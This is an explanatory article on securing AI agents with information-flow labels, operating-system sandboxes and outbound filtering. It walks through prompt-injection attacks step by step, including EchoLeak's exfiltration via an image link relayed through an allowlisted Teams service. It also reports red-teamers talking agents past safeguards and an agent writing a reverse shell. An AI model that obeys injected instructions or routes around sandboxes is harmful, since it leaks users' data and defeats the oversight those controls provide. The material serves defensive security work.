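# Information-flow control and boundary protection for AI systems

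## How AI agents work and which security ideas are applied to them

Information-flow control is a family of computer-security techniques that govern where data may go after a program has read it. For example, it can stop a program from copying a salary table to a public web page, whereas ordinary access control only determines whether the program may open the table. Boundary protection is the coarser and more familiar practice of forcing traffic between two systems through a controlled point, such as a firewall, where it can be inspected or blocked. Both are decades older than today's language models. Security engineers now apply them to AI agents, which read documents, call other software and send data on someone's behalf, because the text an agent reads can change what it does next.

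### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a mailbox on its own. An agent is a language model run in a loop by an ordinary program, which carries out the actions the model requests. For example, the user of an email assistant might type "Summarise this morning's unread mail."

1. The program assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives at that step: the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools (search mail, read, send, delete) and the user's request.
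2. The model produces a tool call. This is a short piece of structured text with the name of a function and its arguments, here "search mail" with "unread" and today's date. Nothing has happened in the mailbox yet.
3. The program parses the call, runs the search under the user's own login and appends the results to the context.
4. The program sends the longer context back to the model, which produces further calls to read the messages. The program runs those too and appends the text of each message.
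5. The loop repeats until the model produces an answer instead of a call, and the program shows the answer to the user.

The model never accesses the mailbox directly. It can affect the outside world only through the program, which receives each call before it takes effect. The context accumulates, so a message from step 4 can still influence every later call in the session.

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A tool server, which anyone can write, sends the agent's program a list of the functions it offers, with a plain-language description of each. The program puts those descriptions into the model's context and forwards the model's calls to the server. This makes it easy to connect a calendar, a code repository and a mailbox to one assistant, but every connected server also adds text written by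 its author to the model's context.

### Instructions and data in one stream

Suppose a stranger wrote one of the unread messages and included a line telling the assistant that the user wants his password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. The program adds that line to the context with the rest of the mail. The model may then produce calls to search for password-reset emails, forward them and delete them. The program runs these calls because they have the same form as calls the user requested.

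This is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an AI system reads, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. The password-reset example comes from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* by the software developer Simon Willison (2025), who traces the problem to how models receive text. Instructions and content are combined into a single sequence of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and the model cannot reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

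Developers use special markers to show where the user's turn and tool results start, and they train their models to give the user's words priority over those of a web page. But the markers are more tokens in the same sequence, and the priority is a learned tendency that the right wording can overcome. Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, say, the name field of a web form and a careless program pastes them into its query. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the query and the user's data separately, so that the database never parses the data as commands, but a language model receives instructions and data through the same input.

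People often confuse prompt injection, in which the user is the victim, with jailbreaking, in which the user tries to get forbidden output from the model. Some writers, including Gavish (2026) in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, add the word "indirect" to keep the two apart. Gavish points out that the attack may need no input from the user. For example, an assistant that sorts mail overnight will read a stranger's message without the user doing anything.

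Poisoned inputs are a related problem with a longer delay. Here the attacker alters training data, a stored document or an entry in the agent's memory in order to change the system's later behaviour. If the stranger's email gets the assistant to save a note that invoices should go to a new address, the note will turn up in the context weeks later with no sign of who wrote it. (Experiments on poisoning have their own literature, some of it about attacks that leave no readable instruction anywhere.)

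### The lethal trifecta

Willison's name for the dangerous combination of capabilities is the lethal trifecta:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any route by which an attacker's text or images can reach the model
- some way to communicate with the outside that could carry the data off

An agent that has access to its user's private data, reads untrusted text, and can send data out can leak that data to anyone who can get a paragraph in front of it. Removing any one of these conditions prevents the theft. The ability to send data out is the easiest to overlook. An agent can do this by using a tool that makes web requests, loading an image from an address that contains the stolen text, or showing the user a link to click.

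The email assistant gets all three capabilities from a single tool. The official MCP server of the code-hosting site GitHub also had all three in an exploit that Willison describes. It could read public issues, which any attacker can file, read private repositories, and create pull requests (proposed code changes) that exposed private material. He also lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated this kind of theft, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to OpenAI's Operator in February 2025. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually with the simplest form of boundary protection, which removes the channel for sending data out but does not make the model harder to trick.

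The trifecta covers only data theft. An injected instruction to delete the mailbox needs only an agent that reads untrusted text and has a delete tool, even if the agent can't read private data or send data out.

### How common the attacks are, and how often they work

In April 2026 Google reported on a search for prompt injections on the public web. Its analysts used Common Crawl, an archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. They first matched known phrases such as "if you are an AI", then had Google's Gemini model judge whether each passage was out of place on its page, then checked the results by hand. The filtering was necessary because most raw matches were articles about prompt injection.

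Much of what remained was fairly tame. Site owners had planted jokes that change a chatbot's tone, guidance for AI summaries, requests to recommend their business over others, and attempts to drive AI crawlers away, including one that lured them to a page that never finishes loading. Google also found a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to wipe the reader's machine, most of them crude. It did not see significant use of the better techniques that researchers had published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute count, so it is hard to judge how much the increase matters.

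The scan provides little evidence about attacks on the email assistant, because Common Crawl skips pages behind a login and most social media, and it contains no private mail. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), who ran a large public competition in attacking agents, name emails, documents and code repositories as the exposed channels. An attacker targeting a particular victim would presumably choose one of those over a web page. Google expects the attacks to grow in scale and sophistication because agents are becoming more valuable targets and attackers can now automate their work.

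Success rates come mainly from system cards, the documents in which developers report tests of a new model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a comparison from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July. The comparison uses a general prompt-injection benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan and gives the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in 15 attempts.

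| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |

On a single attempt, the rate was 0.2% for Opus 5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published these numbers and its own models did best, so the gaps between companies warrant some caution. The improvement from one Claude model to the next is easier to believe.

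Injection success rates also vary widely with the setting. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, at least one succeeded 78.6% of the time, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards. For Opus 4.8 in a browser, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them, according to VentureBeat's reporting on the May 2026 system card. For Opus 5, the browser rate was zero across 129 test scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model matches or outperforms Opus 5 on every injection test in the card, but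 warns that it is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

This progress is real and fast, but it still falls short of what people expect from a security control. Zero out of 129 is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.3%, and even that assumes the scenarios are a random sample of what attackers will try, which they can't be. At a 0.2% chance per attempt, an attacker who sends the same email to 10,000 assistants would succeed with about twenty of them. Benchmarks also use mostly fixed attacks, while attackers who study a defence and adapt their wording to it have defeated many published filters. Willison similarly criticises products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, which is a failing grade by the standards of web security. The companies don't promise more either. Gavish writes that injection is not a problem one solves and moves on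 from, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved.

### Ideas from older computer security

Time-sharing computers in the 1970s posed a similar problem, because users with different clearances ran programs on one machine and nobody could vouch for all the programs. In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson wrote that such a machine needs a reference monitor. This component checks every access, nobody can bypass or alter it, and it is small enough to verify.

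Most everyday systems use discretionary access control, in which the owner of a file chooses who may read it and any program that the owner starts inherits the owner's permissions. This doesn't help against prompt injection. The email assistant runs under the user's login, so when it forwards the password resets, the mail server treats the forwarding as the user's own action. Norm Hardy described the same problem in 1988 under the name "confused deputy". His example was a compiler with permission to write to a system directory. A user who lacked that permission told the compiler to save its debugging output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the file. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets the rules, and neither users nor their programs can change them.

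David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed the best-known mandatory rules for confidentiality at the MITRE Corporation in the early 1970s. Each file and each running program has a level. A program may not read anything above its level or write to anything below it. The ban on writing down protects against programs that contain hidden instructions to copy whatever they read into a public file. The ban blocks the copy even if nobody has found the instructions. An agent with a hostile email in its context is in much the same position as one of those programs.

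Kenneth Biba, also at MITRE, reversed the rules to protect integrity by keeping unreliable data from contaminating reliable data. In his strict version, a trusted program may not read untrusted data at all, so an email assistant could not read email. Biba also described a more lenient "low-water mark" version, which suits agents much better. It lets a program read anything, but the program's integrity level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read.

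Dorothy Denning supplied the general mathematics in 1976. Give every piece of data a label, which records who may see it (confidentiality) or how far to trust its source (integrity). Define an ordering on labels, written ⊑, where A ⊑ B means that data labelled A may flow to a place labelled B. Any two labels must have a join, written A ⊔ B: the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. A set of labels with this structure is a lattice, and a single rule then covers every computation. If a program computes z from x and y, it may store z only where

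label(x) ⊔ label(y) ⊑ label(z).

Denning's analysis also covered flows in which no data is copied. If a program sets a public variable to 1 when a secret is true and to 0 otherwise, anyone who reads the variable learns the secret. These flows are common in agents, where a stranger's email can cause the model to choose "delete" over "archive" even when the tool call contains none of the email's text.

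Taint tracking applies such labels while a program runs, passing them from inputs to whatever the program computes from them. Perl's long-standing taint mode is a simple version. It marks all data from outside the program and stops with an error if that data reaches a system command. A tracker can follow ordinary code statement by statement, but it can't do this inside a language model, where any word of the output may depend on any word of the context. The safe assumption is therefore that every output has the join of all the labels in the context. One email from a stranger then makes everything the model produces afterwards untrusted, and much of the research on agents is about avoiding this without losing the guarantee.

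If labels could only become more restrictive, work would soon stop, so practical systems allow controlled exceptions. Declassification lowers a confidentiality label so that data may leave, as when a user approves a particular attachment. Endorsement raises an integrity label so that others may rely on the data, for instance after a program has confirmed that a string from an email is only a date. Whoever controls these two operations can bypass the restrictions that labels impose, and an approval box that users click through without reading is a weak way to authorize either one.

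Boundary protection does not require labels on data. A gateway is a controlled point through which all traffic between the agent and other systems must pass. For outgoing traffic, or egress, it typically has an allowlist of permitted destinations and refuses everything else. A gateway is inexpensive and works with software that nobody has analysed. However, it does not interpret what the data means, so it does not stop an attacker from sending data out through a permitted destination.

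### A lattice with four points

The smallest useful lattice for agents combines two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, with two confidentiality labels, public and secret. Data may flow from public to secret places and from trusted to untrusted places, but not in the other direction. A flow must satisfy both conditions, which gives the following table.

| From ↓ / to → | Trusted public | Trusted secret | Untrusted public | Untrusted secret |
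|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trusted public** | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Trusted secret** | no (leak) | yes | no (leak) | yes |
| **Untrusted public** | no (corruption) | no (corruption) | yes | yes |
| **Untrusted secret** | no (both) | no (corruption) | no (leak) | yes |

Trusted public data can go anywhere, but untrusted secret data can go only to places with that same label. Trusted secret data can't flow to places labeled untrusted public, or the reverse. The join of those two labels, which applies to data derived from both, is untrusted secret.

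The email assistant's context starts with the user's request, so its label is trusted public, assuming the request contains nothing confidential. The stranger's message is untrusted, and it counts as public because its author already knows what it contains. Once the program appends this message, the context becomes untrusted public. The password-reset email is secret, so after the model has read it too, the context's label is the join of all the labels so far, which is untrusted secret.

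What the agent may still do depends on the sink, meaning the tool or channel through which data leaves or an effect occurs. The user's own screen can be labeled "untrusted secret" because she may see her own secrets and can judge a stranger's claims herself, so the program allows the summary she asked for. Sending mail to an arbitrary address requires a trusted public context. The data must be public because outsiders will read it, and the decision to send it must be trusted because sending has consequences. The program therefore refuses the call to forward the reset emails. It would have refused even if the model had never opened a secret, because a stranger's text could have shaped the decision to send.

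The same rule also blocks legitimate requests. If the user asks the assistant to reply to the stranger with some free slots from her calendar, the reply contains secret data and its address comes from an untrusted message, so she has to declassify the slots and endorse the address. If the model could do both for her, the stranger could influence what is released, because the model's context includes the stranger's text. This would violate robust declassification, the name Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers gave in 2001 to the requirement that an attacker must not be able to influence what a system releases. The lethal trifecta describes an agent in which nothing enforces that requirement.

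### Why the check sits outside the model

A model makes a poor reference monitor, even though developers put a lot of work into getting it to refuse suspicious instructions. Nobody can yet verify a model, because its behaviour depends on the combined effect of billions of numerical weights, which nobody can inspect as they would a short program. The attacker also writes part of the model's input. Any defence that relies on a model, including a second model that screens the text beforehand, has to process the attacker's words to assess them, so their phrasing can affect the result.

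The program that runs the loop doesn't have this problem. It receives each call before it is executed and can check labels, destinations and function names against fixed rules. Neither clever phrasing nor repeated attempts can change whether an address is on an allowlist. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes both kinds of defence at Microsoft, which hardens its prompts and screens inputs for attacks, and has also developed FIDES, an agent design that uses information-flow control to block injections deterministically.

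An outside check depends on correctly assigned labels and on there being no route around the program. It also cannot prevent harm from a flow that the rules permit. In the example above, the stranger's email can still distort the summary on the user's screen, perhaps by causing the model to leave out a warning from her bank, and a lattice does not detect this. A model that resists injection makes such distortions rarer, so developers have good reason to keep improving that resistance even where a stricter mechanism controls what leaves the system.

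## Coding agents in an operating-system sandbox

A coding agent works on a developer's project through a shell, the text interface from which programmers start other programs. Its actions are harder to check from outside than the email assistant's. The program that runs the agent's loop may receive only the command `pytest`, which runs a project's tests, but those tests are programs too, and they can open any file or connection that the developer's login allows. A rule about command names doesn't limit what they open. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, a January 2026 guide from the company's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses, gives this as its main argument for operating-system controls. Every program has to go through the operating system's kernel to reach a file or the network, so limits there also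 cover whatever a command starts. A sandbox is a set of such limits on one program and all its descendants.

### How the kernel decides on a file

Suppose a hijacked agent on a Linux machine requests `cat ~/.ssh/id_ed25519`, which prints the private key the developer uses to log in to servers.

1. The agent's program starts a shell, and the shell starts `cat`. Each process inherits the restrictions of the one that started it.
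2. `cat` makes a system call, which is a request to the kernel, to open the file for reading.
3. The kernel finds the file and checks its ordinary permissions. The developer owns the key and `cat` runs under her login, so this check passes.
4. The kernel calls its security modules through hooks, which are points in its code where a module can refuse an operation.
5. If every module agrees, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a number through which `cat` can read the file. If one refuses, `cat` gets an error and never receives the key.

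The hooks exist because of SELinux, a mandatory access control system that the US National Security Agency presented to kernel developers in 2001. *Linux Security Modules*, by Smalley, Fraser and Vance, recounts that Linus Torvalds responded by asking for a general framework that could support any security model. SELinux gives every process and file a label, and the administrator's policy lists what processes with one label may do to files with another. If no rule lets processes with the agent's label read files with the SSH keys' label, the agent can't open the keys, even though the developer owns them. AppArmor, the main alternative, gives a program a profile that lists the paths the program may use. Common Linux distributions leave most programs that a user starts from a terminal unconfined, so neither module restricts an agent much until an administrator writes a policy for it.

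Landlock needs no administrator. A program names the kinds of access it wants to control, lists the directories where it permits them, and applies the resulting ruleset to itself. Salaün (2022), in *Landlock*, gives the example of a program that may read files only under `/usr`. The program can't undo this later, and its children inherit it. Further rulesets add layers that can only remove access. A request therefore succeeds only if

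ordinary permissions ∧ other modules ∧ layer 1 ∧ … ∧ layer *n*

all grant it. A layer grants access if at least one of its rules, on the file or on a directory above it, does so. The ruleset in this example has no rule for the developer's home directory, so Landlock refuses to open the key.

The macOS equivalent is Seatbelt, which enforces a profile on a process and its children. Agents on Linux also use bubblewrap and seccomp. Bubblewrap gives a command its own view of the file system, in which some directories are read-only or missing. Seccomp is a kernel filter that blocks whole types of system call.

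### What NVIDIA tells companies to restrict

The NVIDIA team considers three controls mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known-good destinations. This stops stolen data from leaving, and it stops a reverse shell, a connection that gives an attacker a live command line on the machine.
- Block writes outside the workspace, the directory that holds the project. A line added to the startup file `~/.zshrc` would run the next time the developer opened a terminal, with no sandbox around it.
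- Block writes to the agent's configuration files, including those inside the workspace.

It recommends six more:

- Block reads outside the workspace.
- Sandbox the whole development environment, including the extensions and tool servers it starts.
- Run the sandbox in a virtual machine with its own kernel.
- Ask the user about every exception each time, without remembering earlier approvals.
- Keep secrets out of the agent's environment and inject them where needed.
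- Clear out sandboxes so that code and secrets don't accumulate in them.

These lists come from the team's experience of attacks, and the guide has no measurements of how much each control helps. NVIDIA's July 2026 follow-up, *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, describes four failures that recurred during six months of assessments. Agents answered anyone on the internal network, even when they held individual employees' credentials. They had tools that allowed arbitrary code execution. Nothing limited their outgoing connections, and their secrets were stored in plain text where the agent could read them.

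The safeguard the team met most often was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour. The testers regularly got past it by claiming to be an administrator or to be "debugging", and one agent wrote and ran a reverse shell for them. Where a company did restrict outgoing connections, the testers had to work through the agent's conversation, which was slower and less reliable. NVIDIA doesn't say how many agents were tested, so it is hard to tell how common these failures are. NVIDIA also develops OpenShell, one of the sandboxes it recommends. Still, most of the advice would apply to any unreliable program with access to a company's systems.

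### Default settings in Claude Code and Codex

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both have built-in sandboxes. The table compares their defaults on a developer's own machine, according to the June 2026 versions of Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on at first launch | No, the user turns it on | Yes |
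| Where commands may write | Working directory | Workspace and temporary directories |
| Network | No domain until the user approves it | Off |
| Protected from writes | Claude Code's `settings.json` files | `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` |
| macOS mechanism | Seatbelt | Seatbelt |
| Linux mechanism | bubblewrap, optionally seccomp | bubblewrap and seccomp |

Codex previously used Landlock on Linux (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis*). Linux security layers can also interfere with each other. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, AppArmor's default policy stops bubblewrap from using a kernel feature it needs, so Anthropic tells users to add an AppArmor profile that allows it.

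By default, Claude Code restricts reading much less than writing. Sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including `~/.ssh`, unless the user adds that directory to a deny list. The `cat` command above would succeed, so the network restriction would have to stop the key from being sent out. The sandbox also covers only shell commands, not built-in file tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that Claude Code runs automatically at certain events). Anthropic's *Sandbox environments* advises users who want one boundary around everything to run the whole program in a sandbox or container, as GitHub does with its workflow agents.

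If a command fails because of sandbox restrictions, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the usual permission rules. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code shows a warning and by default runs commands without it. An administrator can disable both behaviours through centrally managed settings, but developers can still add to the list of commands that run unsandboxed. For its own staff, OpenAI uses a requirements file that allows only the read-only and workspace-write modes. This is closer to mandatory access control, since the person running the agent can't choose full access.

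### Why configuration files need their own rule

Landlock and bubblewrap enforce restrictions on a running command, but the agent's program reads those restrictions from a settings file. If a command can edit that file, a later session may start with rules written by an attacker, and the kernel will enforce those instead. An agent that can edit its own policy is under discretionary control, however strict the developer's original policy seemed.

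Configuration files can also start programs. A hook contains a shell command, and an MCP configuration can contain the command that launches a tool server. NVIDIA warns that agents often run these commands outside the sandbox. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CurXecute, a vulnerability in the code editor Cursor, as one in which injected text led to the creation of a new MCP configuration and then to remote code execution.

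Many of these files are in the project directory, so a rule against writing outside it doesn't protect them. A malicious hook placed there can reach everyone who clones the project. NVIDIA therefore wants users to make such edits by hand, with no option to approve an agent's edit. The two vendors' sandboxes protect their main settings, but neither vendor's sandbox documentation lists `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md` as protected. Agents load these plain-text files as standing instructions, so a malicious line injected into one is also loaded in later sessions. Developers also ask agents to update these files, so a strict ban would probably be unpopular.

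### Five requests from a hijacked agent

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug described in a public issue that contains hidden instructions. Her sandbox enforces NVIDIA's three mandatory controls and also blocks reads outside the workspace.

| Request | Outcome | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read `~/.ssh/id_ed25519` | Refused | No reads outside the workspace |
| Change `src/login.py` | Allowed | None, because the task requires writes in the workspace |
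| Add a line to `~/.zshrc` | Refused | No writes outside the workspace |
| Run the project's tests | Allowed | None, but the tests inherit every restriction |
| Connect to the attacker's server | Refused | No connections off the allowlist |

The two permitted requests together let the attacker run any code, since the agent can write a test and then run it. This achieves little inside the sandbox, which blocks the test as it blocks the agent. It becomes dangerous when the developer runs the tests in her own terminal, or when a build server with access to the company's secrets runs them. The result in the last row also depends on a sensible allowlist. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as `github.com` can let stolen data out, which is a general weakness of outbound filtering.

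### Approval fatigue and the cost of refusals

Developers can also review each action, which NVIDIA calls the most common way to manage injection risk. But people who see many prompts start to approve them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. A sandbox helps by making most prompts unnecessary. According to the software vendor TrueFoundry, Anthropic found 84% fewer permission prompts in its internal tests of sandboxing. That figure doesn't measure whether developers read the remaining prompts more carefully, which matters more for security.

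NVIDIA proposes a tiered policy. The organization using the agent sets denials that no user can override, the agent works freely inside the workspace except on configuration files, specific exceptions cover known needs, and everything else requires approval. OpenAI offers auto-review, which keeps the sandbox but has a second model decide on requests that would otherwise go to the user, such as leaving the sandbox. The action doesn't run if the review crashes or times out. This reduces the number of prompts users might tire of, but the reviewing model can be fooled, and NVIDIA reports that its testers reliably defeated safeguards that relied on a model as judge.

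Agents also finish fewer tasks when the sandbox refuses their actions. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models in agent programs on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work. They compared full administrator ("root") access with an ordinary user account and with a strict policy that also restricted the network and made most of the file system read-only. They didn't tell the agents about the limits. Under the strict policy, success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points and the average cost per task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Seven tasks had no solution that complied with the policy, which could by itself lower a success rate by almost eight points.

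Losing root access seems to explain much of the drop in performance. GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 71.9% to 56.6% when it lost root, and only slightly further, to 53.9%, under the full policy. Grok 4.5 fell from 82.0% to 73.0% without root, then did slightly better under the full policy, at 74.9%. With three trials per task and no confidence intervals, small differences like that last one mean little. Developers don't usually run agents as root on their laptops, so the total drops probably overstate how much an ordinary sandbox would reduce performance.

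### Credential proxies and the confused deputy

An agent needs a credential to push code or query a database, and injected instructions can reach anything in the agent's environment. NVIDIA's testers found tokens in environment variables, shell histories and project files. Even when network rules blocked direct theft, the testers could often get the agent to reveal secrets in its chat replies.

A credential proxy holds the key outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without the key, and the proxy adds it and forwards the request. *Airlock* (2026) describes how OpenShell does this. A small broker beside the agent intercepts every network call with seccomp and passes it to a supervisor outside the sandbox. The supervisor checks the request against the policy, injects the credential and opens the real connection. Landlock restricts which files the agent can access, and an outer barrier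 blocks every network path except the one to the supervisor.

An agent that never receives the developer's credential can't leak it, but can still misuse it through the proxy. If injected text leads the agent to request the deletion of a repository, a simple proxy will attach the credential to that request too. The proxy is then a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example.

Landlock avoids one form of this problem. It fixes certain access rights when a process opens a file, and those rights stay with the file descriptor even if the process passes it to an unrestricted program (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock LSM*). The confined process therefore can't use the other program to exceed those rights. An ordinary web request has no comparable record of who caused it.

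Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, discusses the same weakness in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*, calling a proxy that adds credentials to any request "a confused deputy waiting for instructions". He would give each agent its own identity with few permissions, restrict which destinations it can reach, and let an agent acting for a person do only what both the agent and the person are allowed to do. He would also separate permission to propose an infrastructure change from permission to apply it. These measures limit what a hijacked agent can do, but the proxy will still carry out a harmful request that the agent's permissions allow.

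### Mandatory access control on tool calls

Some researchers apply mandatory rules to tool calls, where a control can depend on what the agent has read. Ji, Wu and colleagues built SEAgent, described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026), with a policy language that borrows from SELinux. They label each tool by what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, and how private and trustworthy its results are. SEAgent records information flows between users, agents, tools and databases in a graph as the agent works. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the graph against its policies and then allows the call, denies it or asks the user.

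One policy denies any path from a tool that returns unverified outside content to a tool of moderate or high sensitivity that writes or executes, even if the path passes through other agents. Another policy denies any path from an unverified agent to a tool of more than low sensitivity. This second policy blocks a confused-deputy attack that the researchers demonstrated, in which a malicious search agent asked a trusted smart-lock agent to unlock the front door.

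On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks with injected instructions, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent, 0.82% against IsolateGPT, an earlier isolation design, and 0% against SEAgent. SEAgent's policies match labels and paths, so its result doesn't depend on how the attacker words the injection. The labels must be correct, however; a language model proposed them and people then checked them.

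On another benchmark, API-Bank, Ji and colleagues found that SEAgent wrongly blocked two tasks. In both, the agent consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. They suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted in a real deployment, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so this would again let untrusted text influence such actions. SEAgent's labels are also static, and it allows any call that no policy matches, whereas NVIDIA recommends denying by default. A user tired of prompts can choose "always allow this pattern", which adds a permanent exception.

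The policy would also be hard to use with the issue-fixing agent. A public issue is unverified outside content, and a shell is a sensitive tool that executes code. With those labels, SEAgent would block the first shell command the agent tried after reading the issue, so the developer would get no fix.

### Requested and injected edits

An operating-system sandbox lets the agent do its job but has no information about why the agent makes a particular change. Suppose the developer wants `src/login.py` to handle long passwords, and the hidden text in the issue contains an instruction to also make it accept expired sessions. The kernel receives both changes as writes by the same process to the same file. An SELinux label on that process identifies the program, and it stays the same whichever text influenced the model.

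Finer confinement helps when a developer can divide the work into stages. *Sandlock* (2026) presents a Linux sandbox that combines Landlock and seccomp and can run the stages of a pipeline under different restrictions, so one stage could read private files while another used the network. The login fix can't be divided this way, because the agent has to read the stranger's description of the bug and edit the code in response. OpenAI advises developers to review Codex's changes as they would any other proposed code, and with only a sandbox in place, the developer has to catch the second edit during that review.

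## EchoLeak and the limits of outbound network filtering

Outbound gateways enforce domain allowlists, like those in a coding agent's sandbox, for whole offices and data centres, and web browsers apply them to the pages they display. In 2025, researchers showed that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, leak company data through a domain that Microsoft had approved.

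### What an outbound gateway can read

Suppose an agent on a company server wants a page from `docs.example.com`, and the company has switched on all the common controls.

1. The firewall around the server refuses every outgoing connection by default, except connections to the company's proxy, a program that makes requests on behalf of others. Software that ignores the proxy and tries to connect directly gets nowhere.
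2. The agent's program gives the proxy the name `docs.example.com`. The proxy checks the name against its allowlist and refuses the request if the name is missing.
3. The proxy decrypts the request. Normally only the agent's program and the destination could read it, so the proxy poses as the destination and opens its own encrypted connection to the real one. This works only if the server trusts certificates that the company issues for the purpose.
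4. A data-loss scanner searches the decrypted text for material that shouldn't leave, such as credit card numbers, strings in the format of an access key, or passages from documents the company has registered as confidential.
5. If the scanner finds nothing, the proxy forwards the request and logs it.

The proxy also looks up the name's IP address. If the server did its own lookups, data could also leak through them, because whoever runs a domain can receive the names that other computers look up under it, and those names can contain data.

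| Control | What it can read | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall with default refusal | Numeric address, port, amount of data | Anything on a permitted route |
| Proxy with an allowlist, no decryption | Host name, timing, amount of data | Any data sent to a permitted host |
| Decrypting proxy | Full web address and content | Any data that breaks no rule |
| Data-loss scanner | Known patterns and registered passages | The same data in another form |

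A proxy that decrypts traffic handles everyone's passwords and private messages in readable form, which makes it a target. Some programs accept only one particular certificate and stop working behind such a proxy, so companies exempt them from inspection. Scanners look for registered passages of text, so they can miss a confidential plan that has been translated or reworded, and language models make that rewording easier.

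Blocking outgoing traffic by default and keeping a short allowlist is simpler, and AI developers do this for their own research systems. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes a rule that denies outgoing traffic by default and requires explicit approval for each external route. The company also uses private links to outside services where it can, which removes some routes to the internet and keeps the allowlist short.

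### From an email to an outgoing request

EchoLeak is the name that Aim Labs, the research team of the company Aim Security, gave to the Copilot flaw with the official identifier CVE-2025-32711. Copilot answers questions by searching the user's emails and files and adding relevant passages to the model's context. Aim Labs built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct how it worked:

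1. The attacker sends an employee an email with instructions for Copilot, worded as an ordinary business request to a human reader. Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected prompts, but it didn't flag this one.
2. The employee later asks Copilot a question about work. Copilot's search brings up the email, which enters the context alongside internal material.
3. The model follows the email's instructions. It writes an answer containing an image whose web address includes sensitive details from the context. Microsoft's output filter removed external links in the usual notation but missed a less common one.
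4. The employee's browser displays the answer and automatically requests the image. It follows a content security policy, which is an allowlist of domains from which a page may load things. The attacker's own domain isn't on it.
5. The image address therefore points to a Microsoft Teams service that is on the list and that fetches other web addresses on request. The service contacts the attacker's server, and the server records the address with the data in it.

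The employee did not have to click anything. The email also included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it, so the employee saw only something like a broken image.

Microsoft rated the flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). In both assessments, recorded in the public vulnerability database GCVE (2025), an attacker can exploit the flaw over the network without an account or any action by the user, and the loss of confidentiality is high. Microsoft also judged that the damage extended beyond the vulnerable component and slightly affected integrity. Under the standard scoring formula, the wider scope alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the effect on integrity raises it to 9.3.

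Microsoft fixed Copilot on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. It disclosed the vulnerability on 11 June and knew of no attacks on customers. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now strips the less common kind of link, along with embedded images, from incoming external content. They add that Microsoft reportedly introduced options to keep Copilot from using external communications in some contexts.

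They also call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection taking data from a production AI system and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. That seems overstated, because Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products, and his own list of demonstrations goes back to 2023. EchoLeak was also a demonstration by researchers.

The attack also complicates the lattice example with the email assistant, which treated the user's screen as a safe place for her secrets. Copilot's answer went only to the screen, but the software that displayed it turned part of it into a network request. A designer who labels the screen "untrusted secret" therefore has to stop it from loading anything from an address the model wrote.

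### What an allowlist approves

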